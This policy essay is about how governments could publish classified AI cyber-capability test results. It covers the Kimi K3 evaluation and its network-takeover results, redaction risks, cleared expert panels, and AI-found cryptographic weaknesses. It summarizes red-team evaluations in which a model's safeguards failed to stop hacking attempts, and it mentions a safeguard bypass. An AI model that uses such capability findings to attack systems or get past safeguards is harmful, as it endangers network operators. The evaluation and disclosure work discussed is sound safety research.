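The joint report on Kimi K3 shows which facts about a hacking test are safe to publish. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published the report on July 23, so defenders had about four days' warning.

The testers used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, and The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. The last column of the table covers a hypothetical case in which both tests were classified and the exploit tasks used flaws the NSA was keeping secret.

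| Published fact | Use to defenders | Use to attackers | If the tests were classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench; GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model in June, scored 24% | Shows how fast free models are improving | Slight; they can try both | Keep, rounded |
| It achieved code execution, meaning it could run its own commands on the target, in none of 41 tasks; the strongest models averaged 20 | Shows that it rarely finishes such attacks alone | Points them to other models | Keep as "none" and "about half" |
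| The tasks use flaws from after 2023 in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome | Shows what software the result covers | Almost none; the flaws are public | Remove |
| How many tasks each model took to each stage of an attack | Shows where the model gets stuck | Shows where a human should take over | Remove |
| It reached step 17 of 32 in the network on average; the strongest US models reached 28.5 | Allows comparison with other models | Slight | Keep the comparison, not the steps |
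| It completed the whole network attack in 1 of 10 attempts | Warns owners of weakly defended networks | Encourages them to keep trying | Keep |
| Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks | Shows that they can't rely on refusals | Saves them one experiment | Keep |
| The network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in | Prevents an overreaction | None | Keep in general terms |

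Only two of the eight rows would have to be withheld: the one that names V8 and the breakdown by stage. Naming V8 is harmless in the real report, but if the flaws were secret, any foreign intelligence service that read the name would know to search Chrome. The breakdown by stage might reveal how the secret tasks worked. The other six rows contain most of the value to defenders.

The results also show how a partial release can mislead. Kimi K3 never achieved code execution on ExploitBench, but it sometimes took over an entire simulated network. Both findings can be true because the network had deliberate weaknesses, so a model could take it over without being able to write a difficult browser exploit. An official could reassure the public by releasing only the first finding, or alarm them by releasing only the second. Someone other than the official who decides on secrecy, perhaps a panel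 of cleared outside experts, should therefore check that a summary is fair.

The edited version also needs to keep the limits of the evidence. One success in 10 attempts is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A summary that reported only that the model "can" take over a network, or that it "usually fails", would leave out both the uncertainty and the effect of repeated attempts.

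If the tests had been secret, an official could have written: "Kimi K3 attacks [widely used software] better than earlier downloadable models but much less reliably than the best American ones. It can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network without help, and its safeguards don't prevent this." A hospital's security manager would learn most of what they would from the full report, but researchers would learn much less, since they couldn't repeat the test or notice that GLM-5.2's score differs from the one in CAISI's earlier report.

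NIST protects test material in another way. Its AI Technology Evaluation grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, July 2026). If NIST keeps that data private without classifying it, the scores are open from the start and no reviewer has to clear them. But a task that teaches someone to make a nerve agent needs stronger protection.

### When releases add up

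Facts that are safe to release separately may not be safe to release together. Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, warned that adversaries could use language models to guess the text behind the black boxes in redacted documents. A box reveals the length of the missing text, and the surrounding sentences give context. If an agency later releases the same document with fewer boxes, an adversary can train a model on both versions to make better guesses. Klein had chaired the government's privacy and civil liberties board and generally favored openness. The concern is more serious now because models have become far more capable since the article appeared.

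For AI tests, the greater risk probably comes from publishing exact scores. Suppose the NSA released the scores of 20 models on its secret benchmark. A foreign analyst could compare them with the same models' results on public tests of browser attacks, network intrusion and industrial control systems. If the secret scores correlated strongly with the industrial control results and weakly with the browser results, the analyst would learn what the NSA worries about most without seeing a single task or exploit. Publishing broad bands such as "below", "near" and "above" the best public models would reveal less but be less useful to researchers.

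Klein recommended testing a proposed release by having a language model try to recover the secrets from it. He also suggested replacing blacked-out text with bracketed descriptions, as Canadian oversight bodies do and as the Kimi K3 example above does with "widely used software". The brackets hide the length of the missing text. Readers have to trust that the descriptions are accurate, so for court opinions and oversight reports, Klein wanted the original authors to write them and the reviewing agency to check only that they are unclassified.

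AI can also speed up declassification. The State Department trained a tool on human reviewers' past decisions and had used it on more than 450,000 diplomatic cables by the time Klein wrote. In July 2025, the CIA showed the declassification board several of its own tools, and a University of Maryland laboratory has been testing which models could help with such reviews.

AI tests need this help because they produce so much text. The Kimi K3 testers allowed up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of words, for each attempt on the network. Much of that is the model rereading its own notes, but if a tenth were new, one attempt would produce about 7.5 million words, which would take a person 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A model on an accredited network could mark the risky passages for a person to check. But a tool trained on past decisions will also learn past reviewers' excessive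 caution, and it could repeat an unnoticed mistake about one exploit in thousands of transcripts. An agency hardly needs AI to review the public summary, which might run to two pages.

### Making publication a duty

Voluntary release depends on officials who may prefer silence, so several proposals would require them to consider publishing. An article in Just Security, written before President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI, called for mandatory declassification review of important documents about the government's own AI systems, including studies of how well those systems work. If removing the secrets would leave a document unintelligible, the agency would have to write an unclassified summary.

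The article's model was the law on the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. Officials must review the court's significant opinions and release them to the "greatest extent practicable". The government has published many descriptions of surveillance programs and agencies' violations this way. Test reports should be easier to release, since they have a regular structure and officials could decide once which parts to make public. But a reluctant agency can interpret "practicable" in a way that lets it withhold more. Test scores also lose their relevance much sooner than surveillance opinions do.

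Any such rule for AI would therefore need a deadline. Existing classification rules allow officials to end secrecy on a set date or when a particular event occurs. For an AI test, an agency could release the overall result when the model goes on sale, the method once the developer has fixed the weakness, and a hacking task once the software's maker has repaired the flaw. If the developer needed more time, an official could extend the secrecy for 30 days at a time and record the reason. Tasks that reveal how to make a weapon would have no release date.

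Deadlines have drawbacks. Testers who expect publication may write blander reports, and a developer may press for a softer verdict before the model goes on sale. Attackers might also infer from a delayed result that a weakness remains unfixed. Agencies could reduce that risk by publishing results in batches, which would make one missing model less conspicuous. Publishing the criteria would help developers prepare but wouldn't reveal how a particular model had performed.

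Congress could also require reports to its committees, but the VEP shows that a loosely written requirement can achieve little. Lawmakers asked for the number of flaws with known fixes but didn't require anyone to collect it. A law on AI tests should name the office that keeps each count and the date by which it must publish them. It could also require an unclassified report with an optional classified annex, instead of the usual classified report with an unclassified appendix. The law on VEP reporting uses the usual format for the annual report, but requires the unclassified one when an agency changes its VEP policy. If AI test reports were unclassified in this way, officials would have to justify each item they moved into the annex.

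The 2026 bills come close to this but don't quite do it. A publication deadline would fit naturally in the AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill on CAISI's role. The American Leadership in AI Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, combines more than 20 earlier proposals, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). One of them would have NIST add AI systems to the National Vulnerability Database, its public list of known software flaws, and set up a process with CISA for reporting new ones. This would publicize models' weaknesses but not their dangerous abilities. Even so, other developers could have learned what to look for in their own models from an entry on the Fable 5 bypass, published once Anthropic had fixed it.

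## Outside experts with security clearances

A public summary of a secret test is useful only if readers believe it, but the officials who write it may have a stake in the result. An outsider who can see the secret evidence could check both the test and the summary. The US government has used cleared outside scientists this way since about 1960, mostly on weapons. Something similar was proposed in October 2026 for the classified hacking benchmark.

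### JASON and the nuclear test ban

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly university professors, who hold clearances and spend part of each summer on questions from government agencies. In 1995 it studied whether the United States could stop testing nuclear weapons and still trust the ones it had. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), negotiations on a ban had opened in January 1994, and non-aligned countries were pressing the nuclear powers for a deadline. Some US defense officials wanted the treaty to allow small explosions, up to the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT.

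*Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) examined every type of warhead the United States planned to keep. The 14 authors included the physicist Freeman Dyson and Seymour Sack, who had designed warheads at the Livermore laboratory, so the group could question the laboratories' explanations. The group looked at each warhead's performance margin, which is the gap between the lowest yield designers expect from its first stage and the lowest yield the warhead needs from that stage. Their evidence came from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, including about 150 of modern weapons in the previous 20 years.

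The full study was classified, but its summary and conclusions were not:

- The United States could have high confidence in its existing weapons.
- Tests of up to 500 tons would add to that confidence only if they continued indefinitely, which would defeat the purpose of a ban.
- Nobody had made a persuasive case that tests below four pounds of TNT, called hydronuclear tests, could detect small changes in the weapons' performance margins.
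- A permanent ban was acceptable if the government paid for a program to monitor aging weapons and kept the right to withdraw from the treaty.

On August 4, 1995, the day after the report's date, a senator read an excerpt from the summary out of context to support spending $50 million on hydronuclear tests. The summary was unclassified, but the Energy Department hadn't yet cleared it for release. The department released the full summary that day, sooner than planned, so other senators could see what the scientists thought of such tests.

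A week later, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He attached conditions much like JASON's, including a program to maintain the weapons and the option to withdraw. The study probably helped, because it countered the technical argument for a 500-ton limit. But Clinton also relied on assurances from the directors of the weapons laboratories and faced pressure from abroad.

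Opponents could use the summary too. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* complained that Drell had reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier review and that JASON had hedged. Anyone could check in the public text that JASON had said continued small tests could increase confidence, but had given them a lower priority than maintaining the weapons and improving their margins. The *White Paper on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000) reprinted the conclusions five years later. The Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* records that a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the same stockpile question after the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

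### The 2006 review of plutonium aging

In 2006, JASON reviewed the narrower question of how long a warhead's pit lasts. The pit is the plutonium core of the warhead's first stage, and radioactive decay slowly damages the metal. Earlier estimates of roughly 45 to 60 years had suggested that the United States would soon need a large factory for new pits. JASON checked newer work by the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories and concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years and that the exceptions had clear remedies.

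JASON published that conclusion in a short unclassified report that left out the design details. Members of Congress who doubted the need for a large factory could cite the 100-year figure without knowing how any warhead worked. But in 2019 JASON wrote that research on aging had fallen short and urged the government to resume making pits as soon as it could.

Several features made these findings usable. JASON chooses its own members, and most have university jobs to return to, so they can risk disappointing an agency. They also saw the evidence behind the laboratories' claims, including secret test data. Their public conclusions were specific. The 1995 summary listed its assumptions, gave yields in tons and pounds, and left it to politicians to weigh the technical value of small tests against their diplomatic drawbacks.

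An AI panel would have less time than JASON, which could spend a summer studying warheads and expect its findings to hold for a while because the designs had changed little for years. The government gets a covered frontier model at most 30 days before trusted partners do. A panel could more easily follow JASON's example by studying the benchmark, since the tasks and scoring should last longer than any one model.

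### Using federal laboratories to check the hacking benchmark

The October 2026 proposal comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In it, Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects to the NSA both setting and applying the threshold, because nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. Liu also objects that the order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

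Liu wants the Defense Department to name federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as outside assessors and suggests four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University

These centers already have cleared staff, secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

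Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and a federal agency decides whether to authorize it. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a company can prepare for the test and dispute a finding. A developer can do neither with a secret benchmark, and would depend on the assessor to notice a broken task or a threshold that made no sense.

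An assessor could be useful without redoing everything. Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks, of which 10 have faulty scoring. An assessor who checked 30 tasks at random would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one faulty task, and finding one would justify checking the rest. The assessor could do this between model releases, without using any of the 30 days. Rerunning the tests on each new model would take longer, and Liu acknowledges that adding an assessor takes time and money.

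The centers' independence is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* describes a long-term relationship with the sponsoring agency, which is "presumed" to let a center give independent and objective advice. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four of Liu's candidates, and the Center for Communications and Computing works mainly for the NSA. Such a center has no reason to favor a developer, but it may hesitate to tell its main customer that their benchmark is poor. The Software Engineering Institute or Lincoln Laboratory would be a better first choice, ideally with a contract that the NSA couldn't cancel.

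*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would create a new center under the Commerce Department. The center could recruit from the same pool as AI companies and would be outside the NSA's chain of command. But its mission would include keeping American companies "the trusted source for global AI solutions", which might make it reluctant to embarrass them. It would also need time to hire and clear its staff, while the existing centers could start within weeks.

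Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on an organization's function, after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA. For example, a partner might have to run a service that many people depend on, employ staff who can fix the flaws a model finds, and protect the model from intruders. A hospital network could then see whether it qualified, even if the partners' names stayed secret. The criteria might favor large organizations, since small ones rarely have a security team, but NIST could let small utilities or hospitals qualify through a shared security provider.

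### Who can get a clearance

People can get a clearance only if an agency or a cleared contractor sponsors them for specific work. A company also needs a facility clearance, for which the government examines its owners and foreign investors. If it wants to store classified information on site, it needs an accredited room too. Large developers can meet these requirements, and OpenAI already has researchers with clearances. A testing group with 20 employees and a foreign donor would find it much harder.

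In 2025, the government took about eight months on average to process a Top Secret clearance. The background investigation cost it more than $5,000, compared with a few hundred dollars for a Secret clearance, which usually takes less time. The delay matters more than the expense, which is tiny compared with the cost of testing a frontier model. The NCSC estimates that criminals could download an equally capable model four to six months after a frontier model comes out, and an expert who applied for clearance at release might still be waiting then. Agencies can grant temporary access sooner, but clearing a group of experts in advance would be better.

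Only US citizens can hold a full clearance. Under a 1995 presidential order, an agency may give a foreign national with special expertise limited access for a specific project if it has compelling reasons and can investigate the last 10 years of the person's life. The person may see only what the government could release to their home country. For contractors' employees, this limited access goes no higher than Secret and excludes Restricted Data and intelligence information. A British expert with a British clearance may get access more easily, because the US and British governments recognize each other's clearances for shared work.

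These limits matter a great deal in AI, where many of the best researchers in American companies and universities are foreign nationals. A clearance program would divide a company's safety team by citizenship, much as the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 did at Anthropic. Team members with clearances couldn't explain a secret finding to those without them.

### Company staff, independent evaluators and universities

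Giving clearances to a few of a company's own engineers would help most with repairs, because they know the model best and can act on a finding at once. They would be judging their employer's product, so clearing them would do the least for public trust. They would also learn about the government's tests, and possibly about rivals' results, and their employer could exploit that knowledge. An agency could reduce that risk by showing them only what concerns their own model.

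Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have less of a conflict of interest, although many depend on developers for access and some for income. They also know how to draw out a model's abilities, a skill that weapons specialists may lack. Giving them clearances would bring that skill to the tests but restrict what they could later publish, which is how they influence the field.

Universities have many experts, but classified work is difficult to do on campus. Many universities ban it there, and their laboratories have many foreign students. Some run separate centers for classified research, as MIT does with Lincoln Laboratory. Professors can also do classified work elsewhere and teach as usual, as JASON's members do. This seems better for AI than trying to clear whole departments.

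| Route | Could see secret tasks | Could examine the model | Could explain findings publicly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC staff | Yes | If the developer or agency provides it | After government review | Their sponsor may run the test |
| Cleared company staff | Those relevant to their model | Yes | Very little | They judge their own employer |
| Cleared independent evaluators | Yes | If the developer agrees | After government review | Few have clearances or secure rooms |
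| Cleared professors | Yes, off campus | If the developer or agency provides it | After government review | Limited time |
| Single secret briefing | Only what officials show | No | Very little | Too short to check the evidence |
| Secure access, no clearance | No | Yes, within agreed limits | Yes, subject to a contract | They can't judge the secret tasks |

### A single briefing

Officials can sometimes share classified information with people who lack a full clearance. In 2018, the Department of Homeland Security arranged one-day access for state election officials so they could hear about threats to voting systems while many were still waiting for clearances. The same approach could work for a utility after a model has broken into its control software, or for a developer whose model is about to come under export controls. When the government moved against Fable 5, a secure briefing might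 have allowed officials to tell Anthropic what the NSA had found.

A briefing works well for delivering a warning, but it doesn't let outsiders assess a test properly. They see the evidence that officials choose, can't rerun anything, and may have no way to ask questions that occur to them later. They also have to keep what they hear secret, so a utility executive would need an unclassified list of fixes to give the company's engineers.

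### Secure access without a clearance

Much of the information an outside evaluator needs isn't a government secret. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out how developers could safely give outsiders access to their models. RUSI, a British defense research institute, published the report, which drew on 39 experts and had financial support from Google. It covers access for companies and independent researchers, but not for government regulators.

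The authors divide access into six types, from sending a model questions to examining its internal workings, training data or computers. With "black-box" access, an evaluator sees only the model's answers. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can study the weights and might find an ability that the model doesn't show in conversation, but could also leak them. For each type of access, the authors rate seven dangers:

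- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from its outputs
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the test should have ended

They match these dangers to technical, procedural and contractual controls and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. Some of the principles resemble the rules for classified information. Evaluators would get only the access their task requires, for a limited time. For example, a group looking for hidden hacking abilities might get the model's weights on a locked-down computer for two weeks, while a group testing refusals would need only an ordinary connection.

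This approach protects only the developer's secrets, so it can't replace a clearance when the government's tasks are secret. But it would let more people, including foreign nationals, test the same model and publish what they found within the limits of a contract. If an uncleared group reported that a model couldn't attack industrial systems, but the NSA's secret test had found that it could, cleared officials would know that one of the tests was probably wrong. They could look for the error without telling the group about the secret result.

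### The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice results

A group without clearances carried out a similar review in November 2026. An internal version of Claude had found new mathematical results about lattice cryptography, which protects data using math problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Several new NIST standards rely on it because it is meant to resist quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumors about the results had spread for two weeks before publication, including false claims that Anthropic had broken RSA, a much older and widely used form of encryption.

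Anthropic showed the results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel that advises on how to disclose and respond to broken encryption. Its 21 cryptographers serve in a personal capacity, and at least five work at institutions in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France. Requiring American security clearances would probably have excluded most or all of those five.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group wrote in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that "several" of its members received the results on November 16. Those members had two weeks before the group published its assessment on November 30, the day Anthropic released four papers. The proofs came in a form that a computer could check, so the cryptographers could concentrate on what the results meant for real systems.

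The papers include a new way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice problems. The panel found that breaking even the smallest versions of NIST's standards this way would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. It expected other researchers to improve the method but didn't know whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It advised organizations to keep switching to the standards and to choose the highest security level they could support. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them, which companies rarely have a reason to publish.

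The panel hasn't published the terms on which its members saw the results, so it isn't known whether they promised to keep the results confidential or whether Anthropic could comment on a draft. The US government also received the results before publication, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

Whatever the terms were, they didn't keep the results within the panel. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who isn't on the panel's list of members, announced on November 30 that he had a copy. He withheld the details out of politeness to the authors but said that the result had nothing to do with RSA. The leak did no obvious harm and helped correct a rumor. A leaked method for breaking into banks would have been far more serious, and relying on politeness to keep it secret would have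 been risky.

### The discoveries that stayed secret

Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice results, with which readers of the announcement could easily have confused it (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and wouldn't name the affected algorithms.

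Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose, and that they were restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods.

| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in current encryption |
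|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Who is known to have seen them early | The US government, several panel members and Kobeissi | The US government and the NCSC |
| What became public | Papers, proofs and the panel's assessment | A warning, advice and a few general facts |
| Who vouched for them publicly | Named outside cryptographers | Officials and the companies |
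| What outsiders couldn't judge | Little, apart from how Anthropic found them | How bad the weaknesses were and how soon others might find them |

The difference in secrecy was mostly reasonable. Nobody can carry out the lattice attack, so publishing it let researchers study it without giving criminals anything to use. Publishing a method that works against current encryption could expose private data before anyone had time to replace the affected systems.

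The official messages were still hard to act on. The agencies announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) treated this as a disagreement between the government and its own agency. Both messages could be right, because replacing encryption takes years and spies can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later. But a bank would also notice that Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew the secret, planned to move their own systems by mid-2027, while the NCSC's deadline for the highest-priority systems remained the end of 2030.

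An outside panel with clearances could have told the bank which schedule to follow without describing the weakness. It could also have estimated how long another laboratory would take to find the weakness, which matters because two companies had already found it. No public account shows that the lattice panel or any other outside group did this.

The NSA found a way to help defenders without naming the weak algorithm: its guidance lists several methods to remove, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies, and doesn't identify any of them as broken. That probably hid which algorithm was weak for a few days. On December 7, *The New York Times* reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much web browsing and messaging, and that Anthropic had known of it since at least October (Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough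 That Threatens Today’s Encryption*).

### When cleared experts can't speak freely

Members of a cleared panel can't give their reasons publicly, so if they announce that a benchmark is sound, a skeptic has to trust a dozen people instead of one agency. JASON partly overcame this problem in 1995 by publishing as much of its reasoning as it could. Before starting work, an AI panel could agree with the agency that its public conclusion will state which tasks it checked, how many models it retested and how confident it is. The agreement could also set a publication date and allow the panel to say publicly if the agency blocks the conclusion.

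Cleared experts may also have to show the government their later writing before they publish it. People with access to intelligence secrets often accept this duty for life, and the courts have enforced it strictly. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he hadn't submitted, although the government didn't argue that the book contained classified information. An AI researcher might have to submit every paper on hacking tests and could lose months while rivals published. The government could limit the duty to the secret project, give reviewers 10 working days, and send disputes to an office outside the agency.

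Experts who criticize an agency also risk losing their access. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts have generally refused to review the government's reasons for denying a clearance. In April 2025, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, the former head of CISA, who had rejected his claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. Evaluators who speak out could therefore endanger their colleagues' clearances as well as their own, which gives them a strong incentive to stay quiet.

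JASON has had similar trouble. In 2002 a Pentagon research agency dropped the group for refusing to accept members the agency had chosen, and in 2019 the Pentagon let its main contract with JASON end. Other government offices took over the funding both times. An AI panel would be safer with several sponsors from the start, fixed terms for members, and a rule requiring agencies to explain any removal to Congress in writing.

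Few experts know language models well, hold a clearance and don't work for a developer or the NSA. If the same people design the benchmark one year and review it the next, they will tend to miss the same problems. Pairing a small cleared panel with a larger uncleared one would help. The uncleared panel could examine the testing methods on public tasks and send questions to the cleared panel, which could investigate them on the secret version of the benchmark.

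A cleared panel may also let more people see the findings without getting them to everyone who needs them. Its members can talk to each other and to officials, but developers, hospitals and foreign partners may learn no more than before. In Tech Policy Press, Merve Hickok quoted the philanthropist Vilas Dhar's warning that "classified review and private collaboration" would settle the gravest questions about AI's power. Adding outside experts to the classified review wouldn't address that concern. Each assessment should therefore come with a version that the developer's uncleared engineers can use and another for the public.

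Panels also tend to settle on wording that every member can accept, which can hide the most useful opinion. Suppose five experts review a benchmark, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw. There is an 83% chance that at least one notices it, but only a 16% chance that a majority does. An expert who notices the flaw may persuade the others, but an agency that wants a clean report has little reason to wait for that to happen.

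A right to publish an unclassified dissent would keep such a warning from disappearing. The dissent could be as short as "one member believes the threshold is too high to catch models that can attack power plants." If officials thought naming power plants was unsafe, it could say "critical infrastructure" instead. Some dissents would be mistaken, and officials couldn't always rebut them without revealing a secret. The panel's majority could respond in the same document, and Congress could ask for the classified reasons behind both views.
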